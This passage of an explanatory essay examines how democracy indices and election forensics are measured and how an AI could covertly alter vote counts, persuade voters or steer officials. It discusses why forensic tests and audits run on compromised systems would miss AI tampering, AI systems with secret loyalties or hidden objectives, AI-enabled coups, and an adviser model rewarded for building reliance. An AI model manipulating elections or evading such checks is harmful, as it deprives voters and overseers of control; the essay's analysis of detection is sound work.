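The choice of questions can matter as much as the rules. V-Dem classifies the United States as a democracy and Georgia as an autocracy, although the Electoral Integrity Project gave their 2024 elections similar scores. Gerrymandering lowered the Project's score for the United States, but none of V-Dem's eight election questions is about district boundaries.

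### Little and Meng's challenge

Expert scores could fall because the experts have become more pessimistic, even if the countries they rate have not changed. Andrew Little and Anne Meng raised this possibility in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They collected indicators that require little judgment, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little evidence that democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade, although expert scores had fallen.

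They suggested that a change in the experts' standards might explain the difference. They could not rule out that governments had become less democratic in ways only experts would notice, but argued that the existing evidence did not justify that conclusion.

V-Dem's rating model does not fully protect against such a change, because it assumes that each expert's thresholds stay the same over time. Suppose that in 2012 Anna, the expert from the earlier example, gave a 3 to an election with fifteen injuries. After years of reading about threats to democracy, she gives a 2 to an identical election in 2024. The model treats her lower rating as a decline in the country. If the other experts have also become stricter, their lower ratings will reinforce the error.

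The average country's liberal democracy score fell from a peak of 0.41 in 2012 to 0.37 in 2025. That whole decline could have occurred because experts everywhere became just strict enough to lower scores by 0.04. But this would not explain why the American score fell by 0.18 in one year, unless experts on the United States became much stricter than everyone else that year.

### Replies and tests for pessimism

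Knutsen and colleagues, several of whom help run V-Dem, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that supposedly objective indicators also depend on choices about what to count and leave out much of what makes a country democratic. They also found little sign in V-Dem's data that growing pessimism had caused the decline. Michael Miller similarly objected that Little and Meng's approach works poorly for established democracies.

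In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues tested experts for pessimism using 19 rounds of surveys by Bright Line Watch, which asks political scientists and the public about American democracy. Experts who had taken part more often were no more pessimistic than the rest. Neither were those who had worked for V-Dem or who spoke out about American democracy on Twitter.

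This is useful evidence against a pessimistic minority of experts driving the scores. It is much weaker evidence against a shared shift in mood, because the test compares experts with each other and would find no difference if they had all become equally pessimistic. The researchers acknowledge that they could not test Little and Meng's hypothesis directly.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel and colleagues trained a program to predict the scores of three democracy indices, including V-Dem's, using only features of a country that anyone can observe. The predicted scores also declined, but later and by less than some of the original indices, and the gap was most noticeable for Freedom House. The researchers concluded that the average level of democracy had stayed the same or fallen modestly.

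Two of these researchers are also members of the V-Dem team, so the criticism comes partly from inside the project. The result supports Little and Meng's suspicion that some expert scores exaggerate the worldwide decline. But a program that uses only observable features cannot detect manipulation that leaves those features unchanged, so it may understate the decline.

### Censorship and election results

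Comparing 2025 with 2015, the V-Dem Institute found that freedom of expression had declined substantially in 44 countries and improved in 11, while clean elections had declined in 22 and improved in seven. V-Dem's four principal investigators found that the average clean elections score had hardly changed over the decade in countries still holding regular elections.

V-Dem's experts and Little and Meng's indicators therefore agree more about elections than the dispute suggests. This counts against general pessimism among the experts, which should have lowered the election scores too. It does not rule out pessimism among the experts on the media, since different people may answer the media questions.

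Counting events such as the jailing of journalists may not show whether the media are less free. If journalists stop writing about corruption because they fear prison, the number in prison may fall even as the media become less free. V-Dem's experts report that self-censorship has worsened in 39 countries. An expert who reads a country's newspapers could notice the missing stories, but might also infer self-censorship where there is none.

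Incumbents' defeats have a similar weakness as a measure of democracy. In Mauritius, the government censored the media and tapped journalists' phones, and V-Dem placed the country in the autocratic grey zone in 2023. The governing party then lost the 2024 election. An indicator based on defeats would count this loss as a sign of healthy democracy, even though voters removed the government despite its abuses.

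The experts' scores for Mauritius are also open to question. The country's liberal democracy index rose from about 0.35 in 2023 to 0.64 in 2025. Some of that increase must reflect the end of censorship and surveillance. But experts who saw the opposition win may have decided that the old system had been fairer than they thought, or rated the new government more highly than its record yet justified.

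## What an AI's covert influence on votes would leave in the data

Researchers designed election forensics and expert surveys to detect manipulation by people. An AI could covertly change an election's outcome by altering the count or by persuading voters, and each would leave different evidence. No case of an AI altering a count is publicly known, so any judgment of how visible it would be has to rely on how the tests work, but researchers have studied persuasion in large experiments.

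### Altered counts without human habits

The forensic tests mostly look for the habits of human falsifiers and the inflated turnout that ballot stuffing causes. Changes computed in one place need not show either. A program has no need to produce round percentages, and it can alter recorded votes without adding ballots, so turnout can stay the same. It also doesn't rely on local officials, who might overdo the fraud or talk about it. The last-digit test usually failed to detect manipulation even by Mack and Stoetzer's participants, who changed figures by hand.

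Shpilkin's method and Mebane's eforensics model would not help much either, because they need many polling stations with genuine figures for comparison, and a change made centrally may leave none.

If carefully altered elections pass the tests as often as honest ones do, passing is not evidence that an election was honest. For example, if there is a 5% chance that someone has carefully altered an election, and altered and honest elections both pass 95% of the time, the chance is still 5% after the election passes.

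A large change would still raise suspicion without a digit test, for example if a party polling at 30% officially won 60%. Detection is harder in a close election, where a small change is enough to alter the result.

### When paper would expose the change

Changing vote figures in a computer does not change the paper ballots. People who count the ballots by hand can find the discrepancy even if the false figures look natural, but only under certain conditions.

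A paper ballot has to show what the voter chose. Hand-marked ballots usually do, but an altered machine could print the wrong name, so voters must read machine-printed ballots before casting them.

The check must also not rely on the computers under suspicion. If one system lists the ballots, draws the sample and shows the auditors scanned images, an AI in control of that system could make a risk-limiting audit confirm the false count. Auditors can avoid this by choosing the sample with dice rolled in public and reading the paper ballots themselves.

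Finally, officials must routinely check the ballots in every election, because a well-made alteration will not leave a suspicious pattern in the returns to prompt a check.

Observers' copies of tally sheets are less useful when a voting machine prints the sheets than when staff count the votes by hand, because an altered machine would print the same false figures on every copy. Online votes leave no paper record.

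### Experiments on persuasion

If an AI only persuades voters, the returns still accurately record the votes cast, and an audit would confirm them. At most, eforensics might misclassify the persuaded voters' ballots as stolen votes, as it can after any successful campaign.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reviews two large studies published that December. In the first, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages before the 2024 election with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2–3 points on a 0–100 scale. By comparison, political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to a realistic estimate.

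The chatbots had more effect when people had opposed the candidate, and when the conversation was about policies rather than personality. Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The effect on the ballot measure was more than ten points, perhaps because few people had firm opinions about it.

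The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), is much larger. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, and the models received randomly assigned instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to supply facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6. Some psychological techniques, such as appeals to the person's own moral values, did worse than the basic instruction.

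They found that giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point to its persuasive effect. Collecting personal data might expose a covert campaign, so the campaign could avoid doing it and lose little. They also found that a small, openly available model became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one, or more so, when a second program chose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. A persuader could run such a model on its own computers, so no AI company would be in a position to notice.

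The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The most persuasive models make the most claims, and more of those claims are wrong. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that lies are not more compelling than the truth (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, typically for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

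The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments was reliably better than the AI.

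Coaching hardly helped the 43 debaters who spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They remained 4.1 points behind. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, which reduced its factual claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants were poor at recognizing false claims, and those claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

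The fourth experiment tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. But persuading people to give away part of a small bonus is a much weaker test than persuading them to change their vote.

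These effects fade. The table gives the follow-up results from the three studies.

| Study | Immediate effect | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| American candidates, 2024 | 2–3 points | About a third after one month |
| British issues, GPT-4o | About 10 points | 36–42% after one month |
| British policies, AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| British policies, human persuaders | 7.3 points | No detectable effect after 5–10 months |

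An AI that talked to voters in January would therefore have little influence on an election in November unless it talked to them again. Nobody knows yet whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

The figures also overstate how many votes would change. A three-point shift on a scale from 0 to 100 does not mean that 3% of people switch candidates. If everyone moved three points towards Harris, only people within three points of the middle would switch, and a polarized country has few of them. The much larger British results concern policies, and people tend to be less committed to their views on policies than to their choice of presidential candidate.

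### One voter in fifty

A small effect can change the winner of a close election. Suppose that one million people vote and candidate A is about to lose to candidate B by 490,000 votes to 510,000, or 49% to 51%. If 20,000 of B's supporters, or 2% of all voters, switch to A, then A wins by 51% to 49%. Just over 10,000 switches would be enough for A to win.

At a station where 400 people vote, one in 50 is eight people. If each voter were equally likely to choose either candidate, chance alone would typically make A's total differ from 200 by about ten, so the shift that decides the election is smaller than the ordinary variation at a single station.

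Polls would not reveal it either. In a random sample of 1,000 voters, the margin of error for each candidate's share is about three points, so a poll that puts A at 49% is compatible with anything from 46% to 52%. A sample of 10,000 would reduce the margin to one point, but real polls also err because some kinds of people do not answer. In 2020, American national polls overstated Joe Biden's lead by about four points on average, which is about as much as persuasion changes A's lead in the example, from minus two to plus two.

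More accurate polls would not solve the problem, because they measure what voters currently think, whatever made them think it. A good exit poll may differ from the result if someone alters the count, but it will agree with the result if someone persuades the voters.

### Reach and attention

Participants in the experiments were paid to have the conversation. A covert campaign would have to find voters and keep their attention, which may be harder than persuading them.

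If one conversation in 25 changes a vote, an AI would have to talk to 500,000 people, half of everyone who votes, to convert 20,000. At 14 minutes each, the conversations would take about 117,000 hours. An AI could hold thousands of them at once, which no team of canvassers could do, but half the voters would still have to take part. If only one voter in ten did, one conversation in five would have to change a vote.

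Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) list several such limits. Online platforms increasingly check who their users are. Messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are, so reach may matter more than persuasiveness. Vargiu and Nai add that voters outside an experiment hear many conflicting messages and can ignore any of them. Rival campaigns can also use AI, and their effects may partly cancel out.

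Secrecy seems to make little difference to how well an AI persuades. According to Nature Asia (2025), the AI in Lin and colleagues' experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try. Other research has found that labelling a message as AI-generated does not make it less persuasive. Requiring such labels may therefore help people trace a campaign but do little to weaken it.

An AI that people already use would have much less trouble reaching voters. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and these conversations can shift their views. Researchers could look for a slight hidden bias by asking a chatbot the same political questions repeatedly, provided that it answered researchers the same way it answers everyone else. Such tests could provide evidence of bias, but they would not show how many votes it had changed.

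### Romania's annulled election

Romania is the best-known country to have cancelled an election because of online campaigning. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single digits, won the first round of the presidential election with about 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and then confirmed the result on 2 December.

Two days later, the president released intelligence documents that described a coordinated campaign for Georgescu on TikTok and compared it to Russian operations elsewhere. Marica's *Venice Commission clarifies conditions for constitutional courts to cancel elections* reports that the court annulled the election on 6 December and ordered the whole process to start again. The returns had not changed in the meantime, and the new evidence concerned social media accounts and money.

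Critics found this evidence thin. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a British think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained "no concrete evidence of Russian interference" and no credible links between Georgescu and Russia. Romanian journalists also reported that the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate, was behind one of the TikTok campaigns that helped Georgescu. If so, the documents may have correctly described the activity as coordinated but misidentified its source. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Georgescu's appeal, but that did not settle whether Russia was responsible.

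In January 2025, the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, published a report on when courts may cancel elections. The commission considers cancellation justified "only under very exceptional circumstances", according to JURIST's *Council of Europe determines legal standards for invalidating elections* (2025). The main criterion is whether the integrity of the election has been "irremediably affected", and cancelling the election should do less harm than accepting a flawed result, according to Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic*.

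The commission did not rule on the Romanian decision itself, but the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH reads the report as showing that the annulment violated several democratic standards.

The commission's criterion is very hard to apply to persuasion. Georgescu finished about 3.8 points ahead of the third-placed candidate, who missed the runoff. Assuming the people the campaign won over would otherwise have stayed at home, it put him in the runoff only if it supplied at least a sixth of his votes. A recount cannot show how many votes the campaign won him, and the documents did not measure this, so the court had to decide without knowing whether the campaign had changed the outcome.

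Georgescu's campaign also attracted attention because his success was unexpected. If the same methods had moved a well-known candidate from 49% to 51%, the intelligence services might have had no reason to investigate.

### How Cold War interventions came to light

Foreign governments have secretly influenced many elections, so their record gives some idea of how such influence becomes known. *Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) lists 117 attempts by the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) to help or hurt one side in another country's election between 1946 and 2000. The United States made 81 of these attempts. Together, they targeted about one in nine of the 937 competitive national elections for the executive in that period.

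Of the interventions, 75 (about 64%) were covert, meaning the average voter did not know about them before election day. Roughly ten of the others had a secret part. Before Thailand's 1969 election, for example, the United States secretly gave millions of dollars to one party. Other methods included spreading scandals or false stories about opponents, and in the Philippines in 1953, someone drugged a candidate just before an important press conference.

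Levin found none of these cases by analysing election returns. His main source for Soviet operations was the notes that Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, compiled over 12 years and smuggled to the West after the Cold War. For American operations, he used congressional investigations, declassified documents, histories and the memoirs of former officials. The Thai payments appear in the records of the committee that approved them.

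This evidence usually came years or decades after the election. Levin published his data in 2016 but ended them in 2000 to allow time for evidence of recent operations to emerge. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends the data to 2014 and rechecks the earlier years for missed cases. The new version has about 161 interventions, 37% more than the original, from 25% more years, but nobody knows how many remain undiscovered.

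Accusations alone are weak evidence of covert influence. In 1953, the West German leader Konrad Adenauer knowingly made a false claim that some of his opponents were secretly taking money from East Germany, while the United States was openly helping him. Levin found false or mistaken accusations fairly common, so he required evidence from official admissions, archives, reliable witnesses or journalists with very good sources.

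On average, an intervention raised the favoured side's vote share by about three points, more than the two points in the close-election example. *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) argues that open interventions work better than covert ones. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* notes that covert ones do especially badly when exposed. But the comparison can include only covert operations that eventually became known, and undiscovered ones may have worked better.

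An AI might leave fewer witnesses than the CIA or the KGB did. Those agencies needed committees to approve payments, officers to deliver them and archivists to file the reports, and any of these people could later talk. An AI running a campaign by itself would need few or none of them. It would still need accounts, computing power and probably money, and the companies that supply these keep records. But investigators would have to know which records to look for, and companies may delete them long before anyone becomes suspicious.

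### Which expert ratings might fall

Experts can take a campaign into account once somebody has exposed it. V-Dem's survey includes questions on how often the government, political parties and foreign governments use social media to spread misleading views or false information. Answers to the Electoral Integrity Project's questions about false information and informed public debate could also reflect a campaign.

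V-Dem's questions about false information are not part of its electoral democracy index. A country could receive the worst possible ratings on them and keep its score and class, unless the experts also lowered their ratings on other questions, such as whether the election was free and fair. Timing matters more in the Electoral Integrity Project's survey. A month after the vote, experts on Romania would have known about the annulment, but experts on Thailand in 1969 would have had nothing to report.

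The wording of V-Dem's questions could also cause it to miss an AI's influence. The questions cover governments and parties, so an expert who believed an AI had acted on its own would have no obvious place to record it. Questions about false information would miss a campaign that used only true claims, chosen to favour one side. The experiments suggest such a campaign could work, because true claims were about as persuasive as false ones.

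## Honest elections with officials steered by an AI

An AI could also influence elected officials without interfering with voters or ballots. Suppose that after a clean election, the new finance minister asks an AI system which taxes to raise, accepts its recommendation and has it draft the bill. Members of parliament then ask similar systems whether the bill is good. Everyone keeps their constitutional powers, and an audit of the ballots would confirm that the rightful winners hold office.

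### How officials could come to follow an AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could come to steer officials without anyone planning it. It argues that governments serve citizens partly because they depend on them. Besides voting, citizens pay taxes, staff the army and the police, and can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems did most of this work, governments would have less reason to care what citizens want, much as states funded by oil depend less on taxpayers. Politicians would still nominally make the decisions, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

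Some politicians already consult AI chatbots. In 2025, *New Scientist* obtained the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the same year that he often used chatbots for a second opinion. Neither case suggests that an AI was directing policy.

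There is some evidence that ordinary users can become more dependent than this. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some people treated the assistant as an authority. Others got complete scripts for personal decisions and seemed to follow them word for word. Ministers may be less likely to rely on an AI this heavily, because they have advisers and opponents who question their decisions.

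In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Oberman (2026) models an AI that can only give advice. The share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice can grow with use, and the AI earns a reward whenever the person approves of an answer. If the relationship lasts long enough, the AI earns the most reward by making the person more reliant on it. In one example, the best strategy never increases reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds but does in sessions of sixteen. A safety test with short sessions would therefore miss the problem. The result is mathematical, and real systems may not behave like the model's ideal adviser.

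Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, are more concerned with people who use AI to seize power. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, but AI systems could replace many of them. A developer could also give a system a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve its users while serving someone else. If several ministries adopted that system, one person could influence them all. An online commenter on the report adds that people who seize power this way have to trust their AI, which would make it easier for an AI with its own aims to take power from them.

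Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for describing a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize and fight back, which could slow or reverse the process. This is a good objection where AI openly takes over government work, since the civil servants it replaces will notice, but it is weaker where the steering is secret, because voters cannot organize against an influence they don't know about.

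Following advice is also a normal part of governing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take back authority. A minister who accepts her economists' advice every year still governs if she could realistically reject it, but that ability is much harder to observe than her actual decisions.

### What V-Dem's index would show

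If the country scores 0.95 on all five components of V-Dem's electoral democracy index, its overall score is 0.86. The score stays at 0.86 if an AI steers the officials without V-Dem's experts noticing, because the elections, parties and press are as free as before.

Now suppose the experts know that the elected officials do not really govern, and V-Dem sets the elected-officials component to zero. The half of the index that multiplies the components falls to zero. In the other half, the four remaining components have a combined weight of seven-eighths, so the weighted sum is 0.95 × 7/8, or 0.83. The index is half of that, about 0.42, which is below the 0.5 that V-Dem requires of a democracy. The index is lower than in the first calculation only because the experts know the officials are powerless, which was equally true before.

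Partial knowledge might not be enough to bring the index below 0.5, which happens only when the component is below about 0.18. If the component fell only to 0.50, the index would still be 0.65.

Even well-informed experts could not produce the 0.42 today, because the component mostly measures how officials take office. If an AI chose the ministers, experts might be able to report this when answering V-Dem's questions about who appoints and dismisses them. If the AI steered only policy, V-Dem would have to change the component or add a question to capture this.

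Some democracy scores might even rise. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a government run largely by AI could have less petty corruption and more efficient public services. It might also enforce the law more predictably, which is one of V-Dem's tests for a liberal democracy. A country that had narrowly failed that test could move up to the top class while its politicians decided less.

### Autonomy and the power to govern

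Two other V-Dem questions are more relevant to this problem. WeSISpedia's *Domestic autonomy* describes one about whether the state is "autonomous from the control of other states" in domestic policy, and WeSISpedia's *International autonomy* describes a matching measure for foreign policy.

Our World in Data's *Domestic policymaking free from foreign influence* (2026) reproduces part of the answer scale for domestic policy. The best answer means that "external political actors" do not directly control domestic politicians. A lower answer covers cases such as the Soviet satellite states in Eastern Europe, where an outside power set rules that the country could not withdraw from.

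An expert who knew that a foreign government controlled the AI could report it here. But the question does not fit if the AI serves a domestic company or politician, or pursues its own aims. An expert might interpret "external political actors" broadly enough to include an AI, although officials could in principle stop using it at any time. Neither question is part of the electoral democracy index, so the answers would not affect it.

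Political scientists have a broader concept, effective power to govern, which an elected government has if no unelected group can overrule its decisions. The Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German assessment of developing and formerly communist countries, scores this directly. Freedom House similarly asks whether freely elected leaders determine the government's policies.

These questions would be an obvious place for an expert who learned about the steering to record it. However, the Bertelsmann index leaves out long-established democracies such as the United States and Britain. Both organizations also rely on assessors, who can report only what they know.

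### Unelected powers in public view

Iran's Guardian Council has 12 members, six of whom the supreme leader appoints directly. It can reject laws passed by parliament and decides who may run for office. In 2024, it approved six of the 80 people who registered for the presidential election. Experts can easily see this, and those surveyed by the Electoral Integrity Project gave Iran 21 out of 100 that year.

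Myanmar's 2008 constitution reserved a quarter of the seats in parliament for the army and required more than three-quarters of the votes for major amendments, so the army could block them by itself. The army also chose the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. V-Dem's component can reflect such arrangements because it covers how legislators take office and who appoints ministers.

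When an army blocks something politicians want, even an informal veto tends to become public. An AI adviser might never need a veto, because if it convinces the president that a policy is a bad idea, the president drops the policy without a conflict. A secretly steered government could therefore look more independent than one that argues with its generals.

### Experts who consult the same AI

Experts who follow a country closely might still notice something odd, such as ministers who cannot explain their own policies. They are less likely to notice if they get their information from the same AI as the ministers.

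Five experts are worth much less than five independent opinions when their errors are related. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, then n experts provide as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five experts are worth about 1.7, and fifty are worth just under two. If they all ask the same AI to summarize the year's politics, the correlation could rise further.

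This formula assumes that the errors are random, but they would not be if the AI deliberately left out signs of its own influence. In that case, one expert who interviews former officials or reads court files may be more useful than ten who rely on AI summaries.

Maerz proposes AI-written briefings with references. The references would help experts catch false statements, but they would do little to reveal what the model had left out.

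### One election under three names

Analysts may also let AI agents, which can write and run code on their own, do the statistical work. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested whether such agents judge an election by its data alone. He gave them the same artificial election returns labeled as coming from the United States, Venezuela or an unnamed "Country X".

Each dataset covered about 12,000 to 16,000 polling stations or similar units in eight regions. It included results from four elections, votes in other contests and details of when each batch was counted. The agents had to estimate how far manipulation had increased the winner's margin and say whether the increase exceeded 0.5 percentage points. The true figure was about 0.9 points, so the correct answer was always yes. But several defensible methods gave lower estimates, which left the agents some discretion.

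Yang tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. He first asked each model, in many wordings, which country's 2024 election was more likely to have been manipulated. All four rated manipulation more likely in Venezuela than in the United States. Each model then analysed ten versions of the data five times under each label, for 600 runs in all.

The agents reported more manipulation when the data was labeled Venezuelan, and they were most likely to conclude that the manipulation exceeded the threshold. They were least likely to conclude this when the data was labeled American, with Country X in between. The label also affected GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, but less than those of the other agents.

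Using background knowledge is often reasonable, and there is strong evidence against Venezuela's official result in 2024. But the agent's user may count the same knowledge twice. Suppose the prior odds of manipulation are 1 to 4, and the data triple them to 3 to 4, a 43% chance. If the agent has already included the prior and the user applies it again, the odds fall to 3 to 16, a 16% chance.

A more serious problem would be an agent that keeps trying different analyses until it gets the answer it expects. Yang found signs of this in a similar experiment on medical data. After finding the correct analysis, all four agents ran more commands when it linked vaccination to cancer, which they considered unlikely, than when it linked alcohol to cancer. When Yang reversed the data so that the correct analysis showed no link, three of the four worked longer on alcohol than on vaccination. He describes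 the evidence for this behaviour in the election task as weaker.

More precise instructions reduced the effect but did not remove it. In the original medical task, GLM-5.2 reported harm in 100% of the alcohol runs and 12% of the vaccine runs. After Yang specified which causal effect to estimate and which variables came after the exposure, the vaccine figure rose to 46%.

The election experiment shows that an American label can make agents miss real fraud. But every dataset contained manipulation, so the experiment doesn't show how often a Venezuelan label would make agents report fraud in an honest election. The agents also worked alone in a single session, without a knowledgeable user who could have challenged their choices.

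An agent that trusts established democracies could easily overlook steering in one of them, though nothing in the study suggests that the agents were trying to deceive anyone. Asking a second agent may not help much, since all four agents had the same opinion of the two countries. Hiding the country's name is a sensible precaution when agents analyze election returns, but it is hardly possible when they assess a country's politics.

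### How the steering might come to light

The more people who know a secret, the more likely it is that one of them will reveal it. If 100 people help to steer a government and each has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will talk that year. With three people, the chance is 3% a year and about 26% over ten years. An AI with few human helpers could therefore be harder to expose than the Cold War interventions were.

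With gradual dependence, by contrast, there may be no secret to leak. Thousands of officials could know that ministers rely on an AI and see nothing wrong with it. A minister who resigned could give valuable evidence, such as that the cabinet had not overruled the system in two years, but only if somebody thought to ask.

Courts and journalists can obtain records of what officials asked and what the AI answered, as *New Scientist* did with Kyle's. These records could show that a minister copied a recommendation, but not necessarily why the AI made it. A single biased recommendation may look sensible, so investigators would probably need hundreds to see whose interests the advice favoured.

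An opposition party could check for steering by putting the government's questions to another company's AI and looking for consistent differences in the answers. This fits Jedlička's argument that people will respond to AI instead of passively accepting it. The comparison would miss a bias that both systems shared, and a difference between them would not show which one was wrong.

Auditors can also examine the AI itself. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on secret loyalties, proposes audits of models and their training data, as well as exercises in which government teams test systems for weaknesses. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams found the objective. The fourth did not, and it could use the model but not inspect its internal workings or training data. A government that buys AI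 as an online service may have similarly limited access.

Finally, policy might drift away from what voters want. This would be most suspicious if parties with opposite programmes won in turn and then governed in the same way. But a gap between policy and public opinion is not a reliable sign of steering, because elected governments often disappoint their voters even when no AI is involved. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States and found that average citizens' preferences had little effect after accounting for the preferences of the rich and of interest groups, though other researchers dispute how to interpret this. An AI could also close the gap between policy and opinion by persuading voters to want what it had already persuaded ministers to do.

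### Testing whether officials depart from the advice

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex laws become, how large a role AI has in making policy, and whether democratic mechanisms still affect the outcome. They admit that researchers often lack an outside standard to judge these measures by. They also leave open how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence.

How often officials reject an AI's advice is weak evidence of whether it is steering them. If they never reject it, they may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the advice may be good. A few rejections would be little evidence of independence, because an official could overrule the AI on five minor matters and follow it on the 95 decisions that affect the budget.

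It would be more informative to have officials write down their own decision before they see the advice. Psychologists use this procedure in experiments on advice and calculate

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice).

Suppose a minister plans to spend £100 million on flood defences, the AI recommends £200 million, and she settles on £180 million. She moved £80 million of the £100 million towards the AI's figure, so the weight she gave its advice is 0.8, on a scale from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely). Testers could also include deliberately bad advice in a training exercise, and an official who gives it as much weight as good advice is not checking it.

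This would still miss earlier influence. If an AI had written the minister's briefings for months, her first choice might already be the one the AI was steering her toward. One test is also not enough, since Oberman finds that a limit on influence certified only when the system is introduced does not account for how reliance can grow later. In his model, clearing the AI adviser's memory often enough removes its incentive to build reliance but doesn't undo earlier harm.

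| Measure | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rejected advice | Officials also follow good advice | Apparently untested as a measure of steering |
| Recording a choice before the advice | Earlier briefings may have shaped the choice | Used in psychology experiments; apparently untested on governments |
| Auditing the AI | May require access to its internal workings | Worked for three of four teams in one exercise |
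| Tracking the complexity of laws | Laws were complicated before AI | Proposed by Kulveit and colleagues; apparently untested |
| Asking experts who really directs policy | Experts may not know | Existing indices do this for armies and other known groups |

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that repeated measurements over time might reveal a loss of human control before the worst effects occur. It also warns that the concept still needs a formal definition, even for military systems alone. Such measurements would be most useful if they began before officials relied heavily on AI, because later there may be no independent decisions left to compare against.
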